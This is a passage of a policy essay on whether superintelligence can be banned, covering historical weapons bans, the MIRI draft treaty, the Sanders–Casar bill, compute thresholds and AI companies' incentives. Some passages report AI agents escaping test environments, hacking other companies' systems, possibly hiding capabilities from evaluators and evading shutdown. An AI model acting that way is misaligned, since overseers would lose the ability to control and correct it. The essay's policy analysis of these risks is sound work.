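People who cite these precedents care most about early timing, but it does not separate the bans that held from those that failed. Nine of the twelve bans were early, including both that collapsed. Scharre and Lamberth explain why timing might work both ways. A government finds it easier to give up a weapon that its forces don't yet depend on and that no officials champion. But nobody knows how useful the weapon will be, so some governments hesitate to sign, and those that do may regret it. Watts also finds undeployed weapons somewhat easier to restrict, but he calls the connection tenuous, because states are unlikely to build a weapon that obviously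 breaks the laws of war.

### How far to trust the pattern

Twelve cases is a very small sample. If four of them count as failures (explosive bullets, balloons, gas and biological weapons) and the five bans on things of low value were scattered among the twelve at random, all five would still land among the successes about 7 per cent of the time. Since there are seven conditions to check, it isn't surprising that one of them shows a pattern that neat.

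Usefulness is a credible explanation because Watts and Crootof both singled it out, and because it also fits weapons outside the table. Submarines and nuclear weapons were very useful, and attempts to ban them failed. But anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended, which may influence the scores. The disagreement between Watts and Crootof over gas shows how much the scoring matters, because the rule has hardly any exceptions on Watts's view but a large one on Crootof's.

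### Whether restraint counts when nobody was tempted

A ban's record is more informative if someone wanted to break it and could have. Eight of the twelve bans have been tested in this way. The ban on expanding bullets and the recombinant DNA pause held cleanly. The norm against gene-edited babies was breached once but survived. The Soviet Union kept to the letter of the orbital ban but built a weapon that came as close as possible to breaking it. The other four tested bans failed.

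The remaining bans cover the seabed, environmental warfare, cloned children and blinding lasers. The laser ban is the hardest to classify. The Pentagon's cancellation of its rifle-mounted laser is evidence that the campaign for a ban changed a decision, but it is weaker evidence of whether the treaty could restrain an army that wanted the weapon today, since no such army is known.

Supporters of early bans can reply that a good ban prevents the temptation from arising. Crootof argues that when states know exactly what a treaty forbids, they are less likely to fund research on related weapons. Without that funding there are no prototypes, and no officers or manufacturers with a stake in them. If so, a ban that nobody ever tested may be the most successful kind.

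But some weapons fell out of favour without a ban. Radiological weapons are one example, and Scharre and Lamberth give three others. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a bayonet with a saw-toothed back edge after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners found with one. Without a formal agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union also held back from neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation rather than blast, and from anti-satellite weapons.

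The last two examples are weaker than they sound, because the United States built neutron warheads in the 1980s, although it never stationed them in Europe, and both superpowers tested anti-satellite weapons. Failures of informal restraint are also much less likely to be listed, because there was no treaty to break. So these cases can't show that informal restraint works as well as a treaty, but they do show that a weapon's absence is poor evidence that a treaty worked.

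Better evidence that a ban worked would be a record of somebody who wanted the technology, could have had it, and gave it up because of the ban. Britain's reluctant acceptance of the rule on expanding bullets comes close. There is no such record for the Seabed Treaty.

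## Can superintelligence be defined clearly enough to ban?

A clear line is the one of the seven conditions that drafters control most directly. By the end of 2026 they had tried to draw one around superintelligence in several texts, mainly the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, the draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Sanders–Casar bill (formally the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act), and Alex Sobel's British bill.

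### What the texts would forbid

The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. That is a demanding standard, because an AI would not meet it if the best humans still did better in a few important fields.

The MIRI researchers define superintelligence by its danger rather than its breadth. They have published their draft treaty as a paper and as an annotated text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. Article II of the annotated text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An AI that passed every exam and won every chess match but could not do that would fall outside the definition.

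Sanders and Casar combined the two tests, and their wording changed within three weeks. When they announced the bill on 3 September, a one-page summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covered AI able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The press release of 23 September, when Sanders introduced the bill, kept the disempowerment test but narrowed the other to AI that "exceeds" humans across "most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

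On the day of the first announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks. If Brockman was right, the first wording would have made Astra illegal, while the second might not have. The second wording still leaves open which humans the AI has to exceed. For example, a model can write a better legal letter than most adults but a worse one than a good lawyer.

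In addition to the automation of AI research, the American bill bans precursor characteristics such as an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.

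Finally, the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which it defines by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the compute limit, or deploy one that was not already on the market, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

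| Text | What superintelligence means | What nobody may do | Compute limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Develop it, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | None | Public appeal with no legal force |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Develop or deploy it, do research that leads towards it, or train a model above the limit | 10²⁴ operations for a new model, 10²³ for further training of an existing one | Research proposal that no government has adopted |
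| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Develop, deploy, own or fund it, or any system with a precursor characteristic | 10²⁵ operations, for the temporary pause only | In committee in both chambers since September |

Sobel's bill has poor prospects, because a bill that an individual MP introduces seldom passes unless the government finds time for it.

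The American bill also faced long odds at first because Republicans controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, called for a pause and a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. But unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump could also veto it.

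Trump has also made the term "superintelligence" less clear. In September he told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. A court would apply the statute's definition whatever officials call the technology, but voters may find it harder to tell a ban on superintelligence from a ban on AI.

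### Banning a capability

Most earlier bans covered something a person does. A doctor who places a cloned embryo in a womb performs a single act and knows what the embryo is. A soldier who blinds people with a laser leaves recognisable injuries, although the laser protocol also depends on what the designer intended.

Superintelligence would be a capability of a finished system. A developer trains a model on thousands of chips for weeks or months, then tests it to find out what it can do. Developers discover some abilities only after customers have used the model for a while. A company could therefore break a ban on developing superintelligence without knowing it until the work was over.

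MIRI's definition is the hardest to test, because the only conclusive proof that an AI could destroy humanity would be for it to do so. Evaluators would have to infer the ability from smaller skills, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and carrying out long plans. They could overestimate or underestimate it, and a model that can deceive people might also hide what it can do during a test. Comparing an AI with humans is easier, since evaluators can give both the same problems. But someone would have to list the domains, decide how many make up "most", and choose which humans to compare it with.

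The American bill partly addresses this through its penalties. The Standard reports that people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Recklessness in law generally means ignoring a known risk, so an engineer with no reason to expect a superintelligence would probably not commit a crime by helping to make one. The new department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Those powers make sense for a dangerous system that humans can still control, but they would be of little use against the kind the sponsors fear most, which they say humans could not control.

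A law can be workable even if its wording is vague. Courts decide every day whether somebody took reasonable care, and the BWC depends on whether a purpose is peaceful. A defender of the MIRI definition could add that hardly anybody thinks a product now on sale could destroy humanity, so disputes about the boundary would be rare. This is a good reply to the complaint that the definition would outlaw ordinary software, but it does not help a regulator decide whether a company may start its next training run, which is the kind of decision the ban is meant to govern.

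### Counting operations instead

Drafters use compute because a regulator can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can make a similar estimate of how intelligent the model will be. The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the MIRI treaty uses as its standard. Chips rarely run at full speed, but at half that rate a thousand H100s would need about 23 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and about 230 days to perform 10²⁵. Someone who knows how many chips a site has and how long they have been running can work out the largest model its owner could have trained there.

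The annotated MIRI treaty closes some obvious ways round the limit. Developers can save computing power by using less precise numbers, so the treaty counts either the total operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. They could also keep training an existing model, so the treaty sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations on any training after the first stage and on any further training of models that predate the treaty. A company planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to report it first and hand over the code. If the new international agency did not answer within 30 days, the company could go ahead, unless the agency had extended the deadline. Smaller runs would need no permission.

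Article II then connects the limits to the definition by assuming that anyone who trains an AI above them without the agency's authorisation aims to create superintelligence. An accuser only has to show how large the training run was, rather than argue about what a laboratory is for, as under the BWC. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a milder rule, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. This brings extra duties, but the company may present evidence that its model does not pose such a risk.

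A compute limit will cover some harmless models, so the MIRI treaty lets the agency's council make exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. A limit also doesn't cover dangerous models that need less training, just as Britain's 1990 cloning law named one technique and seemed not to cover the one used to create Dolly. Article I of the MIRI treaty forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", which resembles Germany's broader cloning law, but the numerical limits in Article IV fit only the current way of building AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other approaches would probably need far less computing power, and that their agreement would not be robust if one of them succeeded.

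The limit also doesn't count the computing done when people use a model after training. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have made models more capable by letting them work on a problem for longer, which adds operations to each use but not to the training total. A regulator could count those operations too, but would then have to watch how customers use AI, which is much more intrusive than watching a few large training runs.

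### Precedents for each article

In their commentary on each article of the treaty, MIRI's researchers cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the CCW, the laser protocol's parent treaty, as precedents for the ban itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises that all its parties should have the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, and the MIRI treaty similarly lets only its parties run supervised AI projects.

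Article III sets up the new agency, modeled on the chemical weapons inspectorate and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The researchers point out that the IAEA was already more than ten years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, so governments could give it the job of inspecting, but no such body exists for AI and the AI treaty would have to create one.

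The precedents cited for the compute limits in Article IV are treaties that contain exact numbers or lists. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships that each navy had to scrap. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 nuclear warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is also mentioned.

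These examples support the individual parts of the plan well. States have accepted international inspectors, numerical limits and restrictions on what non-members can buy. But almost all the treaties dealt with weapons that already existed, and inspectors can count warships and missile silos. A finished AI model is a very long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how many operations its developer used to train it.

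The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a closer match for a compute limit, because it restricted the size of explosions that the other side could measure only indirectly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Each estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic readings, and they disagreed for years about how to convert those readings into kilotons. They brought the treaty into force only in 1990, after agreeing on better measurements, and both kept designing new warheads in the meantime.

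Another weakness of numerical limits is that they encourage people to build right up to them. The naval treaty capped most smaller warships at 10,000 tons, and the leading navies promptly built cruisers of about that size. A company limited to 10²⁴ operations would probably use all of them and put its effort into getting the best possible model out of that number.

Scher and colleagues accept that a precedent cannot show that a measure will work. In the annotated text, they add that they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are best guesses.

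### What a limit permits after three years

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A fixed limit on training operations therefore allows more capable models every year. If the number needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a limit of *L* operations allows a model as capable as one that would take *L* × *g*ᵗ operations today.

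Starting from the American limit of 10²⁵, a factor of three each year gives 10²⁵ × 27, or 2.7 × 10²⁶, after three years. That is nearly three times the threshold at which a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, counts a system as advanced, according to CongressDocket. A company could comply with the law in the third year and still produce a model that would have far exceeded the limit in the first.

The factor of three is uncertain. It comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance halve about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to fourteen months. The table applies that range to the 10²⁵ limit, and the last column shows how far a regulator would have to lower the limit to hold capability where it is now.

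| Pace of improvement | Gain per year | What a 10²⁵ limit permits after three years, in today's terms | Limit needed by then to stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (halving every 14 months) | 1.8 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Central (a factor of three) | 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Fast (halving every 5 months) | 5.3 times | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 7 × 10²² |

The slowest and fastest estimates differ by a factor of 25 after three years, so lawmakers could not safely write a schedule of reductions into the law in advance. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of progress.

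A limit may erode more slowly than this. The estimates come from a period when companies could experiment at any scale they could afford, and a ban on large runs would stop some of the experiments that lead to better methods. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that efficiency gains depend on scale and that small models have improved much more slowly than the usual estimates imply. If they are right, the small models still allowed under a strict limit would improve the least. On the other hand, Ho's data end in 2023 and may miss progress from further training after the first stage, which developers have relied on more heavily since then.

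All the proposals allow their numbers to be revised, but they give that power to different people. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of advanced AI, which Congress would have to approve. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have the secretary of the new department adjust the limit every year. The MIRI treaty would let the head of the agency change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The quickest procedure fits the technology best but gives one official a great deal of power over an industry. The annual adjustment could also raise the limit, if a secretary friendly to the companies decided the old number was holding them back.

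Lowering the limit makes it harder to enforce. At half speed, 100 H100 chips would take more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations, so a regulator could ignore anybody with so few. In the central case, the limit after three years is 3.7 × 10²³, which the same chips would reach in under three months. Chips cost roughly $30,000 each in 2025, going by the price in the MIRI text, so the regulator would have to watch anybody with about $3 million instead of a small number of large companies.

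This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training, which they call controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that if people keep finding better methods, ordinary home computers will eventually be dangerous, and they do not think anybody should monitor those. The American bill approaches the problem through its precursor clause, which Casar says targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. Recursive self-improvement could otherwise speed up the search for better methods. The clause would still leave human researchers free to improve training on small models, and their discoveries would steadily weaken the pause.

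### Whether it is still early

A ban on superintelligence itself would still come before the technology, as most people understand the word, but companies have already trained models that exceed the compute limits. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. If so, companies had been selling models above the American limit for more than three years when Sanders introduced his bill. MIRI's limit is ten times lower. According to Scher and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anybody can download and run, took about five times as much computing as MIRI's limit allows.

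Neither text would withdraw existing models simply because of their size. The MIRI agreement would let people keep using current AI, and the American pause covers new training and unreleased systems. In this respect the proposals are closer to arms limitation than to a preemptive ban, which may be why the precedents for Article IV are treaties about fleets and arsenals that states already had. In 1995 the Pentagon had to cancel a first order of fifty blinding lasers, whereas a halt at 10²⁴ operations would stop a large industry from making a better version of its main product.

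Some of the precursor characteristics have probably already appeared. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems, and that people have used AI to create new viruses. The bill lists unauthorised cyberattacks and help with biological weapons as precursors, so the sponsors' evidence that the ban is urgent also suggests that part of it comes late.

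MIRI's researchers want a halt before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, because such a system could find methods efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware. In 2025 they cited independent experts whose median forecasts for such a system ranged from 2028 to 2033. The American sponsors' claim that today's models already automate AI research need not contradict these forecasts, since "automate" may mean anything from writing code for a human scientist to running the whole laboratory, and the researchers are mainly worried about something close to running the laboratory. But if the sponsors' claim is true in that stronger sense, limits on training are no longer enough. Scher and colleagues say that governments would then have to control how people run existing models, which their draft does not attempt.

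## Do governments and companies have the same reasons to hold back on AI?

Better wording cannot make people want a banned technology less. Most of the early bans that held covered things of little use to anyone who could have made them. AI is already the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies, so advocates of a ban need a different argument. They rely most on the claim that a superintelligence nobody can control would be worthless to its owner.

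### The money

The best figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It took in $17 billion between July and September, up from $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The share sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous stock market debut. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

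None of the earlier bans faced an industry like AI. The United States had spent perhaps $400 million on laser weapons by 1995, which is less than a week of Anthropic's revenue even after adjusting for inflation. No clinic had ever sold human reproductive cloning when countries banned it.

Published figures for AI vary considerably in quality. The largest comes from the Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

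| Figure | Where it comes from | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue: $17 billion in three months | Prospectus filed with the US financial regulator | High, since investors can sue over false figures |
| Anthropic's spending commitments: about $895.4 billion | The same prospectus | High as a total, but it includes deals that run for years |
| OpenAI's revenue: $50 billion a year, as of October | Unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters | Low; OpenAI declined to comment, and it reportedly gave investors the figure while seeking their money |
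| Value of the world's knowledge work: over $40 trillion in 2025 | Anthropic's own estimate for investors | Low as a guide to AI's earnings, since it counts everything such workers produce |

A ban limited to superintelligence would let Anthropic keep its present sales, so these sums overstate what the company would lose immediately. But investors have paid for much more than present sales. The spending commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the current rate. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that the companies' valuations depend on further breakthroughs. Some of the computing would still pay for itself, because customers need it to run existing models. It is hard to say how much of the market value depends on superintelligence in particular.

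The investors may also be wrong. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October amid talk of an AI bubble. A crash might make a ban easier to accept.

### Where are the clones?

Two people argued about the comparison with human cloning on an internet forum when GPT-4 was still a recent model. One wanted a pause on AI and thought governments could enforce it without a police state, because a strong taboo would be enough once the world accepted that human-level AI would by default cause extinction. To support this, they asked how many human clones had ever been born. The other thought a taboo lasting decades was possible but unlikely, mainly because several well-funded companies were already trying hard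 to build such AI. As far as this sceptic knew, no well-funded company had ever tried to clone a person.

The record supports the sceptic on that point, because the people who announced human clones between 1998 and 2004 had far less money and far fewer staff than an AI company.

The sceptic also estimated that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas training a human-level AI might eventually cost about $1 million, and its owner could then copy it onto other computers. Both figures were guesses, and companies now spend far more than $1 million on training. The point about copying is stronger, since every clone needs a new egg, a surrogate and nine months. AI also runs on the kind of chip that people buy for video games, so a taboo on AI would have to cover products that nobody objects to.

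The supporter replied that governments would at first need to ban only huge concentrations of chips, which would not affect individuals for a long time. But the argument from clones depended on the world already believing that AI would cause extinction. When the sceptic doubted that everyone would ever believe this, the supporter agreed it was a massive problem and compared it to asking for a global lockdown in December 2019, before many people had died of Covid.

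### Armies and rivals

Armies that gave up blinding lasers still had guns, and Nixon kept nuclear weapons when he gave up germ weapons. If a superintelligence worked as its builders hoped, a government that renounced it would have no substitute. Codebreaking gives some idea of the military value. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack takes too much computing power to be practical, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. An intelligence agency that found a practical version would want to keep it.

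The leading systems come from a handful of American companies and their Chinese competitors, so a ban would need few signatures. But the makers are rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build it first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays his estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. With blinding lasers, experts had put the lead at up to 20 or 30 years. A short lead gives the leader more reason to want everyone to stop, because it will soon lose its advantage anyway, but makes it much harder for the leader to stop alone.

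The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, particularly because he doubts that China would push the frontier very far if the Americans paused. He also reads Amodei as objecting only to a one-sided halt, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everybody.

There is little evidence of what China would accept. The head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Neither commits the Chinese government to slowing down.

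American companies have the same difficulty with one another. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped its closed environment. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, say the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that stops alone loses customers to the others, whereas Nixon could renounce germ weapons without waiting for Moscow.

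### A prize nobody could control

Advocates of a ban answer that all these calculations apply only to a superintelligence that obeys its owner. They argue that if nobody could control one, a company or an army would lose nothing by not building it, and would avoid a disaster.

Whether a government should build superintelligence depends on the chance of losing control of it. Suppose a government puts that chance at *p*, the value of a controlled superintelligence at *V*, and the harm from losing control at *C*. If nobody else is going to build one, building makes sense only when (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than *p* × *C*, which means *p* must be below *V* ÷ (*V* + *C*). If losing control would be nine times as bad as a controlled superintelligence would be good, the government should stop at any risk above 10 per cent. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

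The answer changes if a rival will build one anyway. A runaway Chinese system would harm Americans as much as a runaway American one, so staying out gives up *V* without avoiding *C*. A leader who thinks loss of control is quite likely could therefore still join the race. The advocates' reply is a strong reason for everyone to stop together, but a much weaker reason to stop first.

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, debated the likelihood of an AI catastrophe in late 2025. Tegmark argued that most scientists in the field have no idea how to control something vastly smarter than people, and that companies should have to prove their systems safe, as drug makers do. Ball said that AI able to do great harm was physically possible but unlikely. He expected that by about 2030 a system might have largely solved mathematics,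 surpassed human lawyers and programmers, and sped up AI research without threatening human control. He put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01 per cent. At that probability, restraint would be worthwhile only if the harm from a catastrophe were about 10,000 times as large as the benefit of going ahead.

Ball later wrote that he had made up the number on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously. The programme's host, Nathan Labenz, who signed the statement, could see no argument that would bring his own estimate below 1 per cent. Neither figure is based on a measurement. Ball argued that researchers cannot learn whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, so a ban would stop them from finding out. Tegmark would presumably answer that researchers should not try to find out through an experiment that might kill everyone.

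The people who build AI mostly accept the logic of the advocates' reply but dispute the odds. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They add that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. In *AI #197*, thezvi goes further and argues that people who have no good plan even for an aligned superintelligence should not be trying to build one.

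David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, said in May 2025 that loss of control was a legitimate worry but that people had hyped it far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). There is more evidence now. In September 2026 a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked the company Hugging Face, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). But incidents like that show companies temporarily losing control of existing systems, and we can still only infer how a far more capable system would behave.

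Nixon's officials had better evidence when they decided that germ weapons were of little use, because the Army had already made and tested them. Even so, Soviet leaders reached the opposite conclusion about the same kind of weapon and expanded their programme. AI also becomes more profitable with each step towards superintelligence, and nobody knows at which step people would lose control of it. To hold back, a government would have to give up visible gains because of a danger it could only estimate.

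Owners and the public may also weigh the risk differently. Anthropic's seven founders hold stakes worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Shareholders receive much of the gain if a company's gamble succeeds, but everyone bears the harm if it fails. A risk that looks acceptable to an owner could therefore be a bad one for everyone else, even if they agreed about *p*.

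### Worry without revulsion

Blinding and cloning carried a strong stigma, and people who wanted the technology often hid their interest or gave it up, whereas AI companies advertise theirs. Public unease about AI has grown, but it is less clear what people object to. Tegmark said in the debate that 95 per cent of Americans in a new poll did not want a race to superintelligence. The institute he helped to found campaigns for the ban, and such results depend heavily on the wording of the question. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) lists growing hostility to AI among investors' worries. Khaleej Times says AI arguably helped the Democrats win the midterm elections, but it describes them as sceptical of data centres, and a voter who objects to a data centre next door may have no view about superintelligence.

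Employees' opinions may matter more than voters', because the cloning bans seem to have worked partly by keeping competent scientists away from the work. In July 2026, 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other laboratories joined one of the appeals that Constantin sees as forerunners of OpenAI's proposal. VandeHei and Allen summarise Axios reporting that, in November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed nobody could safely release their companies' most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. A biologist who tried to clone a child would have lost their career, but AI researchers can voice these doubts and keep their jobs. Anthropic's share sale has also made thousands of current and former employees rich on paper.

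The companies' leaders express concern about control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman says that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more, and that limits on superintelligence can rise as safety improves. At the 1995 Vienna negotiations on blinding laser weapons, nobody suggested allowing more blinding as the technique became safer. The closest parallel is the gene-editing companies, which promise only to wait until the method is safe. That kind of norm can fail if a company merely persuades itself that the evidence of safety is good enough.

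Opinion can change. The supporter in the forum exchange pointed out that eugenics was quite popular in polite society until the Nazis practised it, and expected people to feel disgust at AI once robots were taking their jobs. But eugenics is a discouraging precedent for a preemptive ban, because the revulsion came after the atrocity. Advocates who expect the first superintelligence to be the last would consider a reaction at that stage too late.

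### What the companies asked for

On 30 November 2026, within hours of one another, the heads of several leading laboratories called for limits on AI. Amodei proposed a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Under the limit on self-improvement, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait. Regulators could block a model's training as well as its release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

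The wait would slow self-improvement without preventing it. Even if training were instant, a 90-day wait would allow four generations of models a year and a 60-day wait six. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps make the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety and security work. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, although smaller research continues. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

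OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman present these limits as a way to keep building smarter AI, which they consider imperative. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

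Companies seldom ask governments to restrain them, and there are two explanations for why AI companies do. Amodei gave the public-spirited one in September, when he wrote that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). A law would keep a cautious company from losing ground to a careless one. Sacks gives the cynical explanation, regulatory capture, in which big companies can afford the cost of compliance and start-ups can't. Both can be true. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model suggests that the company means some of what it says, but the delay is a small sacrifice compared with a permanent ban. thezvi, who likes the idea of embedded evaluators, also finds that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised.

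The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research is a better precedent for these proposals than the ban on blinding lasers. Like the companies, the biologists wanted to do the work, and they paused for a short time, expecting to resume under rules. Advocates of a ban can cite the companies' warnings as evidence of danger, but they cannot claim that the companies support a ban.

### Washington

The American government is more reluctant than the companies to hold back on AI. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the UN in September, the same week that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super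 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but Congress had passed no new law by early December.

Sacks argues that if the government had to approve models before release, China would win. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he has also suggested somebody "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose departure set off the September debate. Sacks offers no comparable account of how a mutual halt, the kind the advocates' argument supports, would hurt the United States.

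In the earlier cases, the American government was the maker or the customer. Nixon could end the germ weapons programme by announcing that it was over, and Perry could cancel a laser contract. Private companies build AI, so a president who changed his mind about it would probably need Congress to pass a law to stop them all.

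## Could a ban on superintelligence withstand cheating?

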